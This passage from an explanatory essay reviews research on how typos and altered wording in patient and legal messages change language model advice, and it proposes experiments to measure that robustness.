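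Medical texts often repeat the important information in several forms. On triage cases, where the model judges how urgently a patient needs care, the quick-decision model with 0.8 billion parameters changed no more than 3% of its answers, even when 20% of characters had typos. Whether 3% is small depends on the consequences of the changed answers. At that rate, typos would change 3,000 decisions a year in a service that handled 100,000 messages, although real messages contain far fewer typos.

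The direction in which a model's answers change matters as much as how many change. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patient messages in nine ways, such as typos, extra spaces, uncertain language and changes to gender, while keeping the clinical facts the same. They gave the messages to four models, including GPT-4. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the models became 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. Some of these patients needed medical care, and an overall accuracy score would not show that the errors tended towards recommending too little.

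This result covers all nine alterations, although it is often described as being about typos. Colourful language had the largest effect. The researchers' follow-up work found that clinicians were not affected in the same way. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) similarly finds that models' treatment advice varies more than clinicians' with a patient's gender and writing style. A certificate against character edits would not prevent either problem.

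Joshi and colleagues give an example of how misleading an average can be. Their model labelled a summary about gallbladder cancer as a tumour, while the official label was "digestive system disease". When typos damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model lost the most important fact in the text, but its score improved because it switched to the official label.

There is less evidence from law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that legal AI will do worse for people without lawyers, whose messages are less orderly than a lawyer's. For typos, it relies on research from 2023 that found performance drops of roughly 20% to 33% across general tasks, and it calls for measurements on legal tasks.

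Doses, dates and sums of money may be the weak point in both fields, because they often appear only once. If a patient types "50 mg" instead of "5 mg", no model can recover the intended dose from the number alone, and a model that gave both messages the same answer would be dangerous. Asking the patient to confirm the dose would be safer.

### What would settle the disagreement

The two views disagree about how often current models misread typos. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment of Zhu and colleagues on the newest models with several thousand questions, leaving all numbers and names intact, and giving the same mistyped questions to people. If the models lost no more accuracy than the people did, accidental typos would indeed have become less of a problem. Researchers could also run each model with its reasoning mode on and off, on both typos and invisible characters,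 to see whether reasoning helps only when the original letters survive.

For single edits, researchers could test exactly whether good average accuracy implies safety in the worst case. A hundred SST-2 sentences have at most 3.4 million versions within one edit, few enough short inputs to run them all through an open model and count the sentences with at least one harmful version. If almost none had one, random tests would be good enough for single typos. If many did, high accuracy under random noise would not mean the model was safe from an attacker. People would have to check the harmful versions, because some edits would change the sentence's meaning.

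Small classifiers matter less if larger models can replace them. A fair experiment would test a small and a large model in the same spam filter, give an attacker the same number of attempts against each, and record missed spam, false alarms and cost per message. If the large model withstood the attack at an acceptable cost, replacing the small classifier might be simpler than certifying it.

Synthetic typos are a poor substitute for real ones in medicine. Researchers could collect patients' messages with their original mistakes, make corrected copies, and compare a model's advice on the two. They would need to run each message more than once, because models sometimes give different answers to identical text. Clinicians could then judge which changes in advice would cause harm. To show with 95% confidence that harmful changes affect fewer than one message in 1,000, the researchers would need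 to find none in about 3,000 messages.
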